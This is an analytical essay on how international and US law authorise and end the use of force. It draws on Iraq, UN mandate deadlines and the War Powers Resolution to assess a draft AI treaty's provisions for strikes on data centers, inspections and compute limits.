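The sample clause for the two data centers ends the permission once both sites have been shut down for two weeks. But someone has to verify the shutdown, and the attackers have to accept the finding. Article XII likewise depends on someone establishing that a country is working toward ASI and, later, that it has stopped. Between 1991 and 2003 the Security Council, its weapons inspectors, and the American and British governments argued over who could make such findings about Iraq. In the end the two governments made them on their own and got them wrong.

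### The permission that came back

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. In November the Security Council passed Resolution 678, which gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave. After that date, states helping Kuwait could use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out, to uphold "all subsequent relevant resolutions" and to restore peace and security in the area. An American-led coalition pushed the Iraqi army out in six weeks.

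The UN Security Council set ceasefire terms in Resolution 687 in April 1991. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometers, stop seeking nuclear weapons, and let inspectors check. The resolution did not specify what would happen to the 1990 permission to use force if Iraq broke these terms.

The US Justice Department argued in *Authority of the President Under Domestic and International Law* (2002) that the permission was only dormant. It reasoned that Resolution 678 allowed force to uphold later resolutions, including 687. The ceasefire had suspended the fighting on conditions, so if Iraq broke them badly enough, the other side could treat the ceasefire as void, much as a state can suspend a treaty after a serious breach by its partner. The department concluded that existing resolutions gave "continuing authority" to use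 force.

That reasoning would suit a contract between Iraq and the coalition, but Iraq had accepted its terms from the Council, and in the last paragraph of Resolution 687 the Council reserved the choice of "such further steps as may be required" for itself. After American officials used the revival argument in early 1998 to threaten a major attack, Lobel and Ratner (1999) argued in *Bypassing the Security Council* that states need explicit permission to use force in the Council's name, that everyone should read such permissions narrowly, and that a lasting ceasefire ends them unless the Council extends them. On their view, the Council must decide whether to use force after a ceasefire is broken, and no member can decide that alone. Burroughs, Weiss and colleagues (2002), in *The United Nations Charter and the Use of Force Against Iraq*, a statement that Lobel and Ratner also signed, pointed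 out that the Charter, as a ratified treaty, is also part of American law.

The revival argument has a precedent. American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraqi sites in January 1993, and the UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, said they had a mandate under Resolution 678. But the Council's president had already declared Iraq in material breach and warned of serious consequences. Britain based its version of the argument on that sequence, in which the Council found a breach before states acted on the old permission. Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, noted in March 2003 that the Americans took a different view. They regarded a breach as an objective fact that any government could assess for itself, so nobody had to certify it.

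In November 2002 all fifteen members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 1441. It found Iraq in material breach, gave it a final chance to comply, and told inspectors to report any further obstruction to the Council, which would then meet to "consider the situation". It threatened "serious consequences" without naming them. The wording let each government vote yes and keep its own interpretation. The international lawyer Michael Byers describes the ambiguity as intentional, and thinks it reflects a wish to preserve the rules on the use of force for a better time.

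On 20 March 2003, the day the invasion began, the United States told the Council that the basis of the ceasefire was gone and the 1990 authorization was back in force, while Britain claimed a right to enforce the disarmament resolutions, according to Mary Ellen O'Connell's addendum to Kirgis's *Armed Force in Iraq* (2003). The Council had never found that Iraq had wasted its final chance. Lobel and Ratner's reading is the better one, because if any member can declare a ceasefire void, the defeated country is protected only until one member decides to do so.

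### Inspectors with borrowed equipment

The Council assigned the IAEA to check Iraq's nuclear disarmament and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to check its chemical and biological weapons and missiles. UNSCOM borrowed most of its inspectors from governments. Its leaders had thought they might finish in a year, but Weiner (1999), in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country*, counts more than 7,000 inspectors over seven years.

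The inspectors did not understand how thoroughly Iraq was hiding its weapons programs until 1995. The soldiers and intelligence officers who hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein. An inspector looking for a hidden archive therefore had to learn where the guards lived, how they moved and what they said on the radio, which anyone planning to kill Saddam would also have wanted to know.

UNSCOM needed better surveillance equipment than it owned, and the United States supplied it. Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that for nearly three years American intelligence intermittently monitored the coded radio traffic of Saddam's closest security forces through equipment that inspectors had secretly installed. In March 1998 UNSCOM adopted an American eavesdropping system so secret that, according to Weiner, only a handful of Americans,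 Britons, Australians and New Zealanders had full access to it.

UNSCOM could defend that much, because its mandate included finding out how Iraq hid weapons, and the guards were hiding them. An operation that The Washington Post revealed in March 1999 is much harder to defend. American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, they did so without UNSCOM's knowledge and to gather information unrelated to its mandate.

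The story rested on unnamed officials and documents. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quoted a White House spokesman who acknowledged gathering intelligence, said that all of it supported UNSCOM, and would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known. Two months earlier, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, had said that his inspectors were "absolutely not" spies, as RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) reported. He may well have believed this, but a chairman cannot vouch for his equipment without knowing what is inside it.

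### One hundred targets, twelve of them weapons plants

In November 1998, with American and British forces about to attack, Iraq promised to cooperate fully again. The Council asked both inspection bodies whether it was doing so, and on 15 December they gave different answers. The IAEA reported that it had received enough cooperation to do its work, while Butler reported that Iraq had not provided the full cooperation it promised.

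Neither answer had much effect on the decision to attack. Washington and London had ordered the strikes on 13 December, expecting a negative report, according to Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Unceartain After Strikes on Iraq*. The Council was meeting to discuss the two reports when it learned that the first strikes had begun.

American and British forces carried out Operation Desert Fox over four nights. A month later, the defense analyst William Arkin published a breakdown of the targets in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (The Washington Post, 1999). The categories below are the Pentagon's.

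| Category | Planned | Hit | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defenses | 34 | 24 | Missile sites |
| Command and control | 20 | 18 | Five palaces, Baath party headquarters, state radio and television |
| Weapons security | 18 | 18 | Headquarters and barracks of Saddam's special guards |
| Weapons industry and production | 12 | 12 | Missile research centers, a biology laboratory |
| Republican Guard | 9 | 9 | Corps and division headquarters |
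| Airfields | 6 | 5 | Bases for helicopters and drones |
| Economic | 1 | 1 | An oil pipeline installation near Basra |
| Total | 100 | 87 | |

Arkin regrouped the Desert Fox targets by what he thought each site was for. He counted 49 that belonged to the regime itself, 35 for air defense, 13 connected with weapons, and three army bases that might threaten Kuwait. Scher and colleagues describe Desert Fox as a campaign to degrade Iraq's ability to produce weapons of mass destruction, but by the Pentagon's count only 12 of the 100 targets fit that description. Zenko, in *Is Operation Desert Fox a Useful Comparison for Bombing Iran?*, notes that UNSCOM was already monitoring several of those 12 full time with cameras.

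The Pentagon defended the other targets on the grounds that the special guards had blocked inspectors and moved weapons, some airfields housed drones that might spray germs, and smuggled oil paid for scientists as well as bodyguards. Arms Control Today accepts that the institutions protecting the weapons also protected Saddam, which made the two roles hard to separate. This is a fair defense of bombing a barracks whose soldiers hid missile parts, but not of bombing party headquarters or Saddam's own sleeping quarters, which were also a target.

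Government Executive's *Desert Fox target toll climbs past 75 Iraqi sites* (1998) reported Defense Secretary William Cohen's assurance that the strikes were meant to degrade Iraq's military capabilities, not to destabilize the regime. But President Clinton, announcing the strikes, said the best way to end the threat for good was "with a new Iraqi government". The Pentagon's overview, *Operation Desert Fox*, also listed a goal of showing Saddam the consequences of violating international obligations. That goal is punitive, and almost anything a ruler values is a suitable target for punishment. The Washington Institute, a think tank, judged that the operation also had an unacknowledged goal of shaking the regime's hold on power.

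General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the operation, insisted on bombing only sites that his staff had identified with a high degree of certainty. This sensible rule probably made the target list worse, because it limited strikes on weapons but not on the regime. Planners could not locate secret chemical or biological stores that precisely, so few weapons sites qualified. They could locate the guards precisely, because UNSCOM had spent years mapping them. According to Arkin, the folders that inspectors had compiled on particular buildings became the basis for the pilots' folders.

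A coalition attacking AI facilities could make the same swap. If it did not know where the 50,000 missing chips were, but inspectors had recorded the address of the ministry that licensed the project, a rule requiring good intelligence would favor bombing the ministry.

### What the bombing cost the inspectors

Butler pulled his staff out just before the attack for their safety. Many newspapers later wrongly reported that Iraq had expelled them, as the media watchdog FAIR documented. The withdrawal warned Iraq. The CIA's *Iraq* (1999), a joint intelligence assessment declassified in March 2026, estimated that Iraq had about 18 hours to move equipment. The strikes destroyed some items that were too big to move, including an engine test stand and probably Iraq's only two working wind tunnels. But most engineers survived, much of the critical machinery was already elsewhere, and missile development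 could recover within a year. The strikes had little effect on the chemical, biological and nuclear programs.

Iraq did not let UNSCOM return. In the same assessment, the CIA said it believed Iraq had stockpiles of chemical and biological agents, though their size was uncertain and their location unknown. Iraq had no such stockpiles. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991. Because Iraq had done this in secret and kept poor proof, it could not show that it had largely met the demand. Zenko quotes a later Senate finding that the CIA had no sources of its own on Iraq's weapons programs after 1998.

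Iraq also had less and less reason to seek certification that it had disarmed. Under Resolution 687, the ban on its oil exports would end once the Council agreed that disarmament was complete, but the United States could veto that agreement. In a March 1997 speech, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said Washington did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam had many other motives for obstruction, but the speech gave him reason to think that even perfect compliance might not end the sanctions.

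In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its staff worked for the UN, not for the governments that had lent them, and its head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence flow only from governments to inspectors. UNMOVIC entered Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Blix told the Council that the remaining tasks would take months, and the head of the IAEA reported no sign of a revived nuclear program. The invasion began on 20 March. Britain's Iraq Inquiry later found it unclear on what grounds Tony Blair had concluded that Iraq was in further breach.

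Blix's reports still helped keep the Security Council from approving the war, although they could not prevent the invasion. The United States and Britain wanted another resolution but could not get the votes, partly because the independent inspectors were visibly at work and asking for more time.

### Easier to bomb than to inspect

The draft agreement would rely on the same mixture of national spies and international inspectors. Its technical body, the CTB, would have no intelligence service, because Scher and colleagues thought it would be unprecedented to create one good enough to reassure governments. The CTB would instead collect whistleblower reports and whatever the parties' agencies chose to share. The United States and China would each also run a separate verification effort.

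A member that suspects a site in another member state notifies that state's government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. If the explanation is inadequate, the accuser can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the site, which requires the Council's consensus. The suspected state must then admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from a member state may search vehicles leaving the site. The search provision is a good one and might have caught the trucks in the running example. If the Council finds a violation, it can require the state to give up hardware, and it can call for sanctions or recommend a Protective Action.

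The consensus requirement gives the United States and China each a veto over any challenge inspection, including one on their own soil. But Article XII lets a single party attack on "credible evidence" without a vote. If either country vetoed a member's request to inspect a site, that member could still bomb the site without having seen it.

Scher and colleagues say they modeled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, though its default is the opposite. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. No member asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, perhaps because each feared retaliation in kind. Still, large states have accepted a rule that keeps the interested parties out of the decision.

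The draft requires the CTB to give everything it receives or generates, including what inspectors learn, unfiltered to the United States and China, the two strongest military powers in the agreement. The leak from UNSCOM was a scandal, but the draft would make this kind of sharing mandatory. There is a case for openness, since both rivals would get the same files and neither would need to spy through antennas hidden in the cameras. But a third country admitting inspectors would know that floor plans, power connections and staff lists would reach the governments most able to use them for an attack. Scher and colleagues write that gathering chips in declared facilities would also make the chips easier to disable.

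The CTB's director-general would need courage to resist those two governments. Under the draft, the Executive Council would appoint the director-general for four years, could renew the term once and could recall the director-general. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Bustani had been trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have meant inspections there while Washington was making its case for war. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstaining, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Recall under the draft would need consensus, so one hostile government could not remove a director-general by itself, but it could quietly refuse a second term.

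### Can the attacker veto the all-clear?

The draft ends a Protective Action upon "coalition certification" that the prohibited activity has stopped. Suppose the United States has bombed the two data centers, both are dark, and China and most other members think the job is done. The draft does not name the body that issues the certificate. It defines the coalition as all the parties, acting through the Executive Council and the CTB, so there are three candidates:

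- If the CTB certifies, the United States can veto the certificate, because each Executive Council member may veto the CTB's decisions.
- If the Executive Council certifies, it needs consensus, and the United States can withhold it.
- If all the parties certify together, the draft has no voting rule for them to use.

An operation can also end when the target's chips are verifiably surrendered or destroyed, which is a slightly more promising route for the target. Elsewhere the draft has the CTB supervise the destruction of chips and keep a certificate for each batch. The target's government could collect those certificates and claim that it had met the condition. But the United States could call each certificate a CTB decision and veto it, or argue that chips remained unaccounted for, as 50,000 would be in the running example. Otherwise, the operation ends only when the attacker itself finds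 that the threat has passed.

An attacking government with a seat on the Executive Council could probably block certification that the threat has ended for as long as it liked. If the United States were the attacker, this veto would give it a legal advantage, even if China objected. Members promise not to answer a proper Protective Action with reprisals or sanctions, and until a certificate is issued, the United States could claim that its operation is still proper.

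A smaller member that attacked its neighbor would have no veto, so it would need a patron on the Executive Council. A patron might be glad to help if the neighbor were allied with the patron's rival. If the United States and China attacked together, either could prolong the operation after the other wanted to stop.

Scher and colleagues included the vetoes because the agreement is worthless without both countries, and each will refuse to let a technical agency overrule it on a matter of survival. The vetoes could also guard against certifying too early. UNSCOM's leaders were badly wrong about how soon they could finish, and an agency that mistakenly certified the end of an ASI project might not get a chance to correct itself. But the United States and China hold the vetoes regardless of which government has the best evidence, and when one of them is the attacker, it has the most to lose from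 admitting that the operation is over.

A short amendment would fix the worst part of the problem if it denied any Executive Council member using force a vote or veto on whether the threat has ended. The United States and China would resist it, though each might come to favor it when imagining the other as the attacker.

### A limit that takes 2.8 hours to pass

The draft's rules on certifying a threat also have to work before a training run passes the limit of 10^24 operations. The draft counts one H100 as 989 trillion operations a second, so a site with 100,000 of them performs about 9.9 × 10^19 a second and would reach the limit in roughly 2.8 hours. Real training runs lose time to communication between chips and to breakdowns, but even at a third of full speed the site would pass the limit in under nine hours. The table shows how much the same site could do during each period that the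 draft allows.

| Step in the draft | Time allowed | Operations by 100,000 H100s | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection teams reach a declared site | 12 hours | 4.3 × 10^24 | 4.3 |
| A state admits a challenge inspection | 24 hours | 8.5 × 10^24 | 8.5 |
| A state acknowledges a concern | 36 hours | 1.3 × 10^25 | 13 |
| A state explains itself | 5 days | 4.3 × 10^25 | 43 |

The site could have finished a training run three times the size of DeepSeek-R1's before the suspected government had to confirm receiving the complaint, and before the Executive Council had met. Scher and colleagues hope the timetable is fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling before they attack, but concede that five days may be too long.

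The five-day period works for small clusters. About 2,300 H100s would take the full five days to reach the limit, so a smaller cluster would still be under it when the explanation was due. The procedure is therefore too slow for the large clusters that intelligence agencies can find, and they may never find the small ones.

This does not prove that a coalition has to strike within three hours, because the limit is deliberately low. At full speed, the 100,000 chips would need nearly 12 days to reach 10^26, which the largest training runs had passed by 2025, and training a model much larger than existing ones would take weeks or months. But a government that treats the breach itself as the emergency will say it cannot wait for anyone's certificate, and it can cite Article XII's exception for time-sensitive situations.

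The two sites also took time to build. Housing 100,000 H100s means finding about 140 megawatts of electricity, pouring concrete and importing the chips, which takes many months and is visible from orbit. Certification that starts when the training run starts will almost certainly fail, but it could start when the electrical transformers arrive.

### Standing inspectors, outside panels and a separate body to close

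Standing inspectors address the timing problem best. The draft already requires members to accept continuous checks at declared facilities and to get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors before any run above 10^22 operations. The 100,000 chips would pass that lower threshold in under two minutes, so only someone already in the building could stop an unapproved run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that most technical ways of checking what chips are doing need years of development, but that people with physical access can often do this instead. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, which prevents efficient training across the groups while still letting them run finished models.

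A country outside the agreement would have no obligation to admit inspectors, but it might accept less intrusive monitoring. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors stood outside certain factories for years, weighing the vehicles that left and sometimes x-raying them. Observers at the gates of the two data centers could similarly watch for trucks full of servers, and a meter at the substation would show whether the chips were running. Neither method would reveal what the chips were computing.

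Pulling the observers out before an attack would warn the target, as it warned Iraq. Eighteen hours may not be enough to empty a large site, since 100,000 H100s in standard eight-chip servers weigh about 1,600 tonnes, or 80 heavy truckloads. But it is more than enough to carry off copies of the models. Leaving the observers in place during an attack would be worse than giving that warning.

The other difficulty is that inspections can be used for spying. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that in AI each improvement in verification tends to make something else worse. More access reassures the other side but exposes secrets, and better AI tools can extract more from whatever access there is. UNMOVIC's rules are a reasonable starting point. Inspectors would work for the agency, accept intelligence from governments and give none back. They would publish only the facts the mandate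 depends on, such as electricity use at each site, and keep floor plans confidential. The draft would need to drop its rule that the CTB pass everything to Washington and Beijing, and both governments would find that change very hard to accept.

A panel that excludes the attacking states would deal with the conflict of interest more directly. It could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule and exclude the target too. The panel would be weakest in the most likely case, a joint American and Chinese operation, because nearly every member would depend on one of them for trade or protection. It would also lack the attackers' satellites and informers, and governments that had already made up their minds would object that it had not seen the secret evidence. The panel therefore needs its own observers. Its ruling might still fail to bind anyone, as Blix's reports did, but an attacker that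 continued would have to defy a published finding.

One body should open a mandate and another should close it. Opening one means judging what a country intends and how dangerous its project might become, mostly from secret intelligence. That is a political decision, and it should need broad agreement. Closing one means checking whether particular machines are running. An agency that has publicly declared a threat will find it awkward to announce a month later that the threat is over, and more awkward to announce that it never existed. A separate closing body has no earlier judgment to defend. If its test is physical, it can consist of engineers, and nobody should be able to veto their measurements.

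The closing body still needs to know how much doubt it may accept. In 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Those numbers came from each government's judgment of how much uncertainty it could accept, not from seismologists, and the resulting treaty left out underground tests. The Council never settled in practice how much doubt it would accept about Iraq, so any unexplained document could keep the case open. The sample clause for the two data centers avoids this by setting the acceptable level of doubt before the first strike.

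One risk of having a separate closing body is that the target stops work for two weeks, then restarts once the mandate is closed. But closing the mandate would end only the permission to bomb, and the observers would stay at the gates. If the owners gathered the 50,000 missing chips at a new site, the opening body would probably have time to consider a new case. If they scattered the chips, both bodies might fail to notice, but a longer war against the country's government would not necessarily find them either.

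## Time limits, renewal votes and the power to stop an operation

An expiry date is simpler than requiring someone to certify that the threat has ended. Permission to use force lapses on a known day unless those who want to continue win a vote, whereas without an expiry date those who want to stop have to win one. This matters a great deal in the Security Council, where one permanent member can veto any resolution, including one that would end a war it is fighting.

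### The reverse veto

A UN Security Council resolution normally stays in force until the Council passes another to end it. A permanent member that wants an operation to continue can therefore veto the second resolution and preserve the operation's legal basis, even if the other fourteen members want to end it. David Caron, an American international lawyer, called this power the reverse veto in 1993.

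The problem dates from the Council's early years. In June 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings, so the Council could recommend that states help South Korea repel the North's invasion without facing a Soviet veto. When the Soviet delegate returned in August, he could veto new resolutions but could not undo that one. In October American-led forces fighting under the UN flag crossed into North Korea, and China entered the war soon afterward. The United Nations Command, set up that summer, still exists.

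Security Council Resolution 678, which in 1990 authorized states to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, had no end date. The Institute of International Law (2009), an association of legal scholars, concluded in a report on authorized force that this made the Council's supervision "rather illusory". The Council could not settle the later dispute over whether the 1991 ceasefire had ended the authorization, because the United States or Britain could have vetoed any resolution declaring it over.

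Because of the reverse veto, a permanent member that abstains gives up most of its control over an operation. On 17 March 2011, Russia or China could have blocked the use of force in Libya or traded its consent for an end date. Both abstained, and after the resolution passed neither could use its vote to stop the bombing.

### Deadlines in Security Council practice

Resolution 678 drew heavy criticism, and the Council became more careful. The lawyer Niels Blokker reviewed the practice in 2000 and found that later authorizations tended to have narrower purposes, time limits and regular reporting duties. When France offered to send troops to Rwanda in June 1994, the Council authorized the operation for two months, and the troops left on time. But the Council has never applied these limits consistently.

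| Resolution | Operation | Duration | Who needs a new vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 678 (1990) | Gulf War | No limit | States that want it to end |
| 929 (1994) | French force in Rwanda | Two months | States that want it to continue |
| 1031 (1995) and successors | Bosnia | About a year at a time | States that want it to continue |
| 1244 (1999) | Kosovo | Twelve months, then indefinite | States that want it to end |
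| 1973 (2011) | Libya | No limit | States that want it to end |
| 2793 (2025) | Haiti | Twelve months | States that want it to continue |
| 2803 (2025) | Gaza | Until 31 December 2027 | States that want it to continue |

Kosovo and Bosnia make the best comparison because they are close together and NATO led both forces at first. Resolution 1244 set up the Kosovo force for twelve months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". The Council has never decided otherwise, and NATO troops are still there. The same rule also works against NATO's members. Resolution 1244 affirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty, and in 2007 Russia's threatened veto made Western governments give up trying to replace the resolution with a plan for Kosovo's supervised independence.

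The Bosnia force, which the European Union took over in 2004, needs a new UN Security Council resolution roughly every year. The Security Council passed another in October 2025, thirty years after the first. Renewal votes can become routine, and they are unlikely to end an operation that most members are content with. But they give members with doubts some bargaining power. In 2021 Russia agreed to renew the force only after the drafters removed all mention of the High Representative, the foreign official who oversees Bosnia's peace settlement.

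A member can also use a renewal to pursue an unrelated quarrel. In February 1999 China vetoed an extension for UN peacekeepers in Macedonia, weeks after Macedonia had recognized Taiwan. China said the troops were no longer needed. A month later NATO began bombing neighboring Yugoslavia, and hundreds of thousands of refugees soon fled to Macedonia. The Western diplomats who drafted Resolution 1244 that June had good reason to avoid renewals, but without them the mandate would always be hard to change.

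On 27 October 2011, all fifteen members of the Security Council supported Resolution 2016, which ended the permission to use force in Libya at an unusually precise time, 23:59 local time on 31 October. The chairman of Libya's new governing council had asked NATO to stay until the end of the year, and the Security Council refused. But Gaddafi was already dead and the intervening governments were ready to leave. If Britain, France or the United States had wanted another six months, any one of them could have vetoed the resolution. NATO had also set its own 90-day limits and renewed them twice. Governments already committed to the war decided on those renewals, so the limits did little to make anyone reconsider it.

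Recent mandates usually have end dates, but some run much longer than others. In September 2025 the UN Security Council authorized a force against gangs in Haiti for an initial twelve months. In November it authorized a stabilization force for Gaza until the end of 2027, more than two years, with a written report every six months. Part of the Gaza force's task is to prevent the rebuilding of military infrastructure. Like preventing the rebuilding of data centers, that task has no natural end, so the end date matters more than it would for a force sent to guard an airport.

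A deadline also gives Council members a chance to act on the reports they receive. Resolution 678 asked states to keep the Council regularly informed, and Resolution 1973 required monthly reports, but neither set an end date, so members who disliked what they read could do nothing about it. In Iraq after the 2003 invasion, a deadline gave the Iraqi government bargaining power. The Institute of International Law notes that Resolution 1511 required the Council to review the American-led force within a year. Later resolutions extended the force's authority until the end of 2008. To stay beyond that date, the United States had to negotiate with the Iraqi government, and the resulting agreement required American troops to leave by the end of 2011.

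### A trigger instead of a date

Caron's own remedy went beyond time limits. *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal* (Galbraith, 2015) explains that the Council can make its resolutions easier to undo, for example by including a rule that the veto does not apply to a vote on ending them.

The Council tried something similar with Iran. Resolution 2231 of July 2015 endorsed the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear program and lifted earlier UN sanctions. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015) calls its unusual exit clause a "trigger termination" because any one of seven countries could end the resolution's main provisions. A country that believed another had seriously broken the agreement could notify the Council, and the sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto favored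 the country that had given notice.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, two months after the American bombing. A Security Council vote to keep the sanctions lifted failed in September, and they returned at the end of the month. Iran, Russia and China refused to recognize them. The United States had tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear agreement, but most of the Council ignored the attempt on the grounds that the United States was no longer a participant. The procedure prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but it couldn't make governments agree that it had been properly triggered.

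The same device could end a permission to use force. A resolution might provide that if five Council members object in writing, the permission lapses after 14 days unless the Council votes to keep it. Five is a guess, but if one objection were enough, a friend of the target could trigger the lapse on the operation's second day, and nobody would vote for such a mandate. A trigger works best alongside an end date, so that the Council can stop an operation that goes badly wrong before that date.

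### The American sixty days

National legislatures can also set deadlines. The best-known deadline is in the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973, after years of undeclared war in Vietnam and Cambodia. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. Unless Congress authorizes the operation, the president must end it within 60 days of that report, or 90 if the troops need the extra time to withdraw safely. Congress can order an earlier withdrawal.

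In the spring of 1999, the bombing of Yugoslavia outlasted the 60-day limit in the 1973 War Powers Resolution by more than two weeks. A House vote to authorize the campaign had failed in a 213–213 tie. Congress then voted money for it, and the Justice Department later argued that this amounted to approval, although the resolution provides that funding does not count as authorization unless the bill expressly says so. Members of Congress who sued President Clinton lost because the courts found they had no standing.

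President Obama found another way around the limit in Libya. When the 60 days ran out on 20 May 2011, American drones were still firing missiles and American tankers were still refueling allied jets. In June the administration told Congress that none of this counted as "hostilities". Its lawyers argued that the mission was limited and unlikely to escalate, that no ground troops were involved, and that Libyan forces could hardly shoot back. The New York Times reported that the Pentagon's top lawyer and the acting head of the Justice Department's legal office had advised Obama that the operation did count as hostilities. On a single day that month, the House voted 295 to 123 against authorizing the operation and 238 to 180 against cutting off most of the money for it.

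The 2011 argument would fit an attack on a data center well. Cruise missiles, stealth bombers and malicious code expose few Americans to return fire, so a president could claim that the 60 days had never started. But the argument covers only the danger to American forces during the strike. Retaliation can fall far from those forces, as it did when Iranian drones hit Amazon's buildings in the Gulf.

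### Sixty words against al-Qaeda

The 60-day limit doesn't apply if Congress has authorized force, and an authorization without an end date can last for decades. A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress let the president use force against those who had "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" them, and against anyone who harbored those people. The authorization names no country or group and has no end date.

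The 2001 law at least tied the permission to one event, but successive administrations applied it more broadly. They used it against "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, a phrase that is not in the law, and later against al-Shabaab in Somalia, which formed several years after the attacks. In 2014 the Obama administration applied it to the Islamic State, arguing that the group had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq. By then al-Qaeda had expelled the group, and the two were fighting each other in Syria.

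Each extension had some justification, since the groups were violent and some had sworn loyalty to al-Qaeda. Congress also knew about the operations and kept funding them. But no member ever had to vote specifically on a war in Somalia or against the Islamic State. In December 2025, 14 years after American troops had left Iraq, Congress repealed its 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war there but left the 2001 law in force.

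An AI mandate could stretch in the same way if it named an organization instead of a place. For example, it might permit force against "associated developers" as well as the company that owns the two data centers. Because engineers change jobs, companies rent each other's chips, and anyone can download a published model, a lawyer could within a few years connect almost any AI laboratory in the world to the original company. The sample clause avoids this by naming two sites, and an end date would require a new argument for using force even if someone found a way around that limit.

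### Two chambers against the Iran war

The war that began on 28 February 2026 tested the War Powers Resolution harder than any conflict since 1973. President Trump had no authorization from Congress, and the resolution's 60-day limit expired on 1 May. The Takshashila Institution's *Analysing US Congressional oversight over the Iran war* describes how Trump wrote to Congress that day that hostilities had been terminated. The White House based this claim on the April ceasefire. But the United States blockaded Iran's ports after the ceasefire, and a blockade is traditionally an act of war. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* argued in May that the administration was violating the 60-day limit.

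By the count in Anderson's *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (2026), congressional opponents of the war had failed in nine votes, seven in the Senate and two in the House, before several Republicans changed sides.

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Senate | 50–47 | Moves a joint resolution to end the war out of committee |
| 3 June | House | 215–208 | Passes a concurrent resolution to end the war |
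| 23 June | Senate | 50–48 | Passes the same concurrent resolution |
| Mid-September | House | 220–204 | Passes another measure to end the war |

The June vote was the first time since 1973 that both chambers had passed a resolution directing a president to withdraw forces from hostilities, according to Zengerle's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (2026). Four Republican senators voted with all but one of the Democrats, and two Republicans were absent. Trump called the vote "poorly timed and meaningless". When the truce collapsed in July, he declared it over and resumed the bombing, according to Finucane and Bridgeman's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026). By the September vote, reported in AP's *US House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026), Trump was expected to veto anything that reached his desk.

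The resolution failed to stop the war because it was a concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers but never goes to the president. Congress chose this kind of measure for the War Powers Resolution of 1973 so that a simple majority of Congress could end a war without the president's agreement. Ten years later, in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, the Supreme Court held that Congress can change anyone's legal duties only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president to sign or veto. Most lawyers think the ruling also invalidates the withdrawal provision of the War Powers Resolution, though no court has ruled on it.

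A joint resolution does have the force of law, but the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. A president and 34 senators can therefore keep a war going even if everyone else in Congress opposes it. This is another reverse veto, this time in a national legislature. The 1973 law was meant to require a president to win majority support for a long war, but since 1983 opponents have in practice needed two thirds of each chamber to end one.

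The June resolution also had an exception for forces needed to defend the United States or its allies from imminent attack. A government that had justified the whole war as self-defense could probably have continued much of it under that exception.

Anderson argues that such votes still matter legally. Presidents defend their power to use force without authorization partly by pointing to two centuries in which Congress rarely objected, and a vote of both chambers is a plain objection. Judges have also suggested they might hear a war powers case if Congress and the president had reached a "constitutional impasse". Congress could use a concurrent resolution to authorize a lawsuit in its own name, which it has never done. These arguments are reasonable, but courts have avoided such cases for half a century, and even if a court took one, the war might spread before it ruled.

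### Withholding the money

Congress has more power over money, because the president cannot spend what it has not provided. The Constitution's ban on funding an army for more than two years at a time acts as a sunset clause. Opponents of a war don't have to override a veto if they can decline to pass the next funding bill.

They rarely have that choice, because the bill that pays for the war usually pays for everything else too. Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, explains that even after November's election the Democrats will lack the votes to defeat a filibuster in the Senate or override a veto, so they will have to attach limits to legislation that the president badly wants. Opponents of American support for the war in Yemen used this approach during Trump's first term. They could not override the veto of their resolution, but they got some restrictions into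 the annual defense bills.

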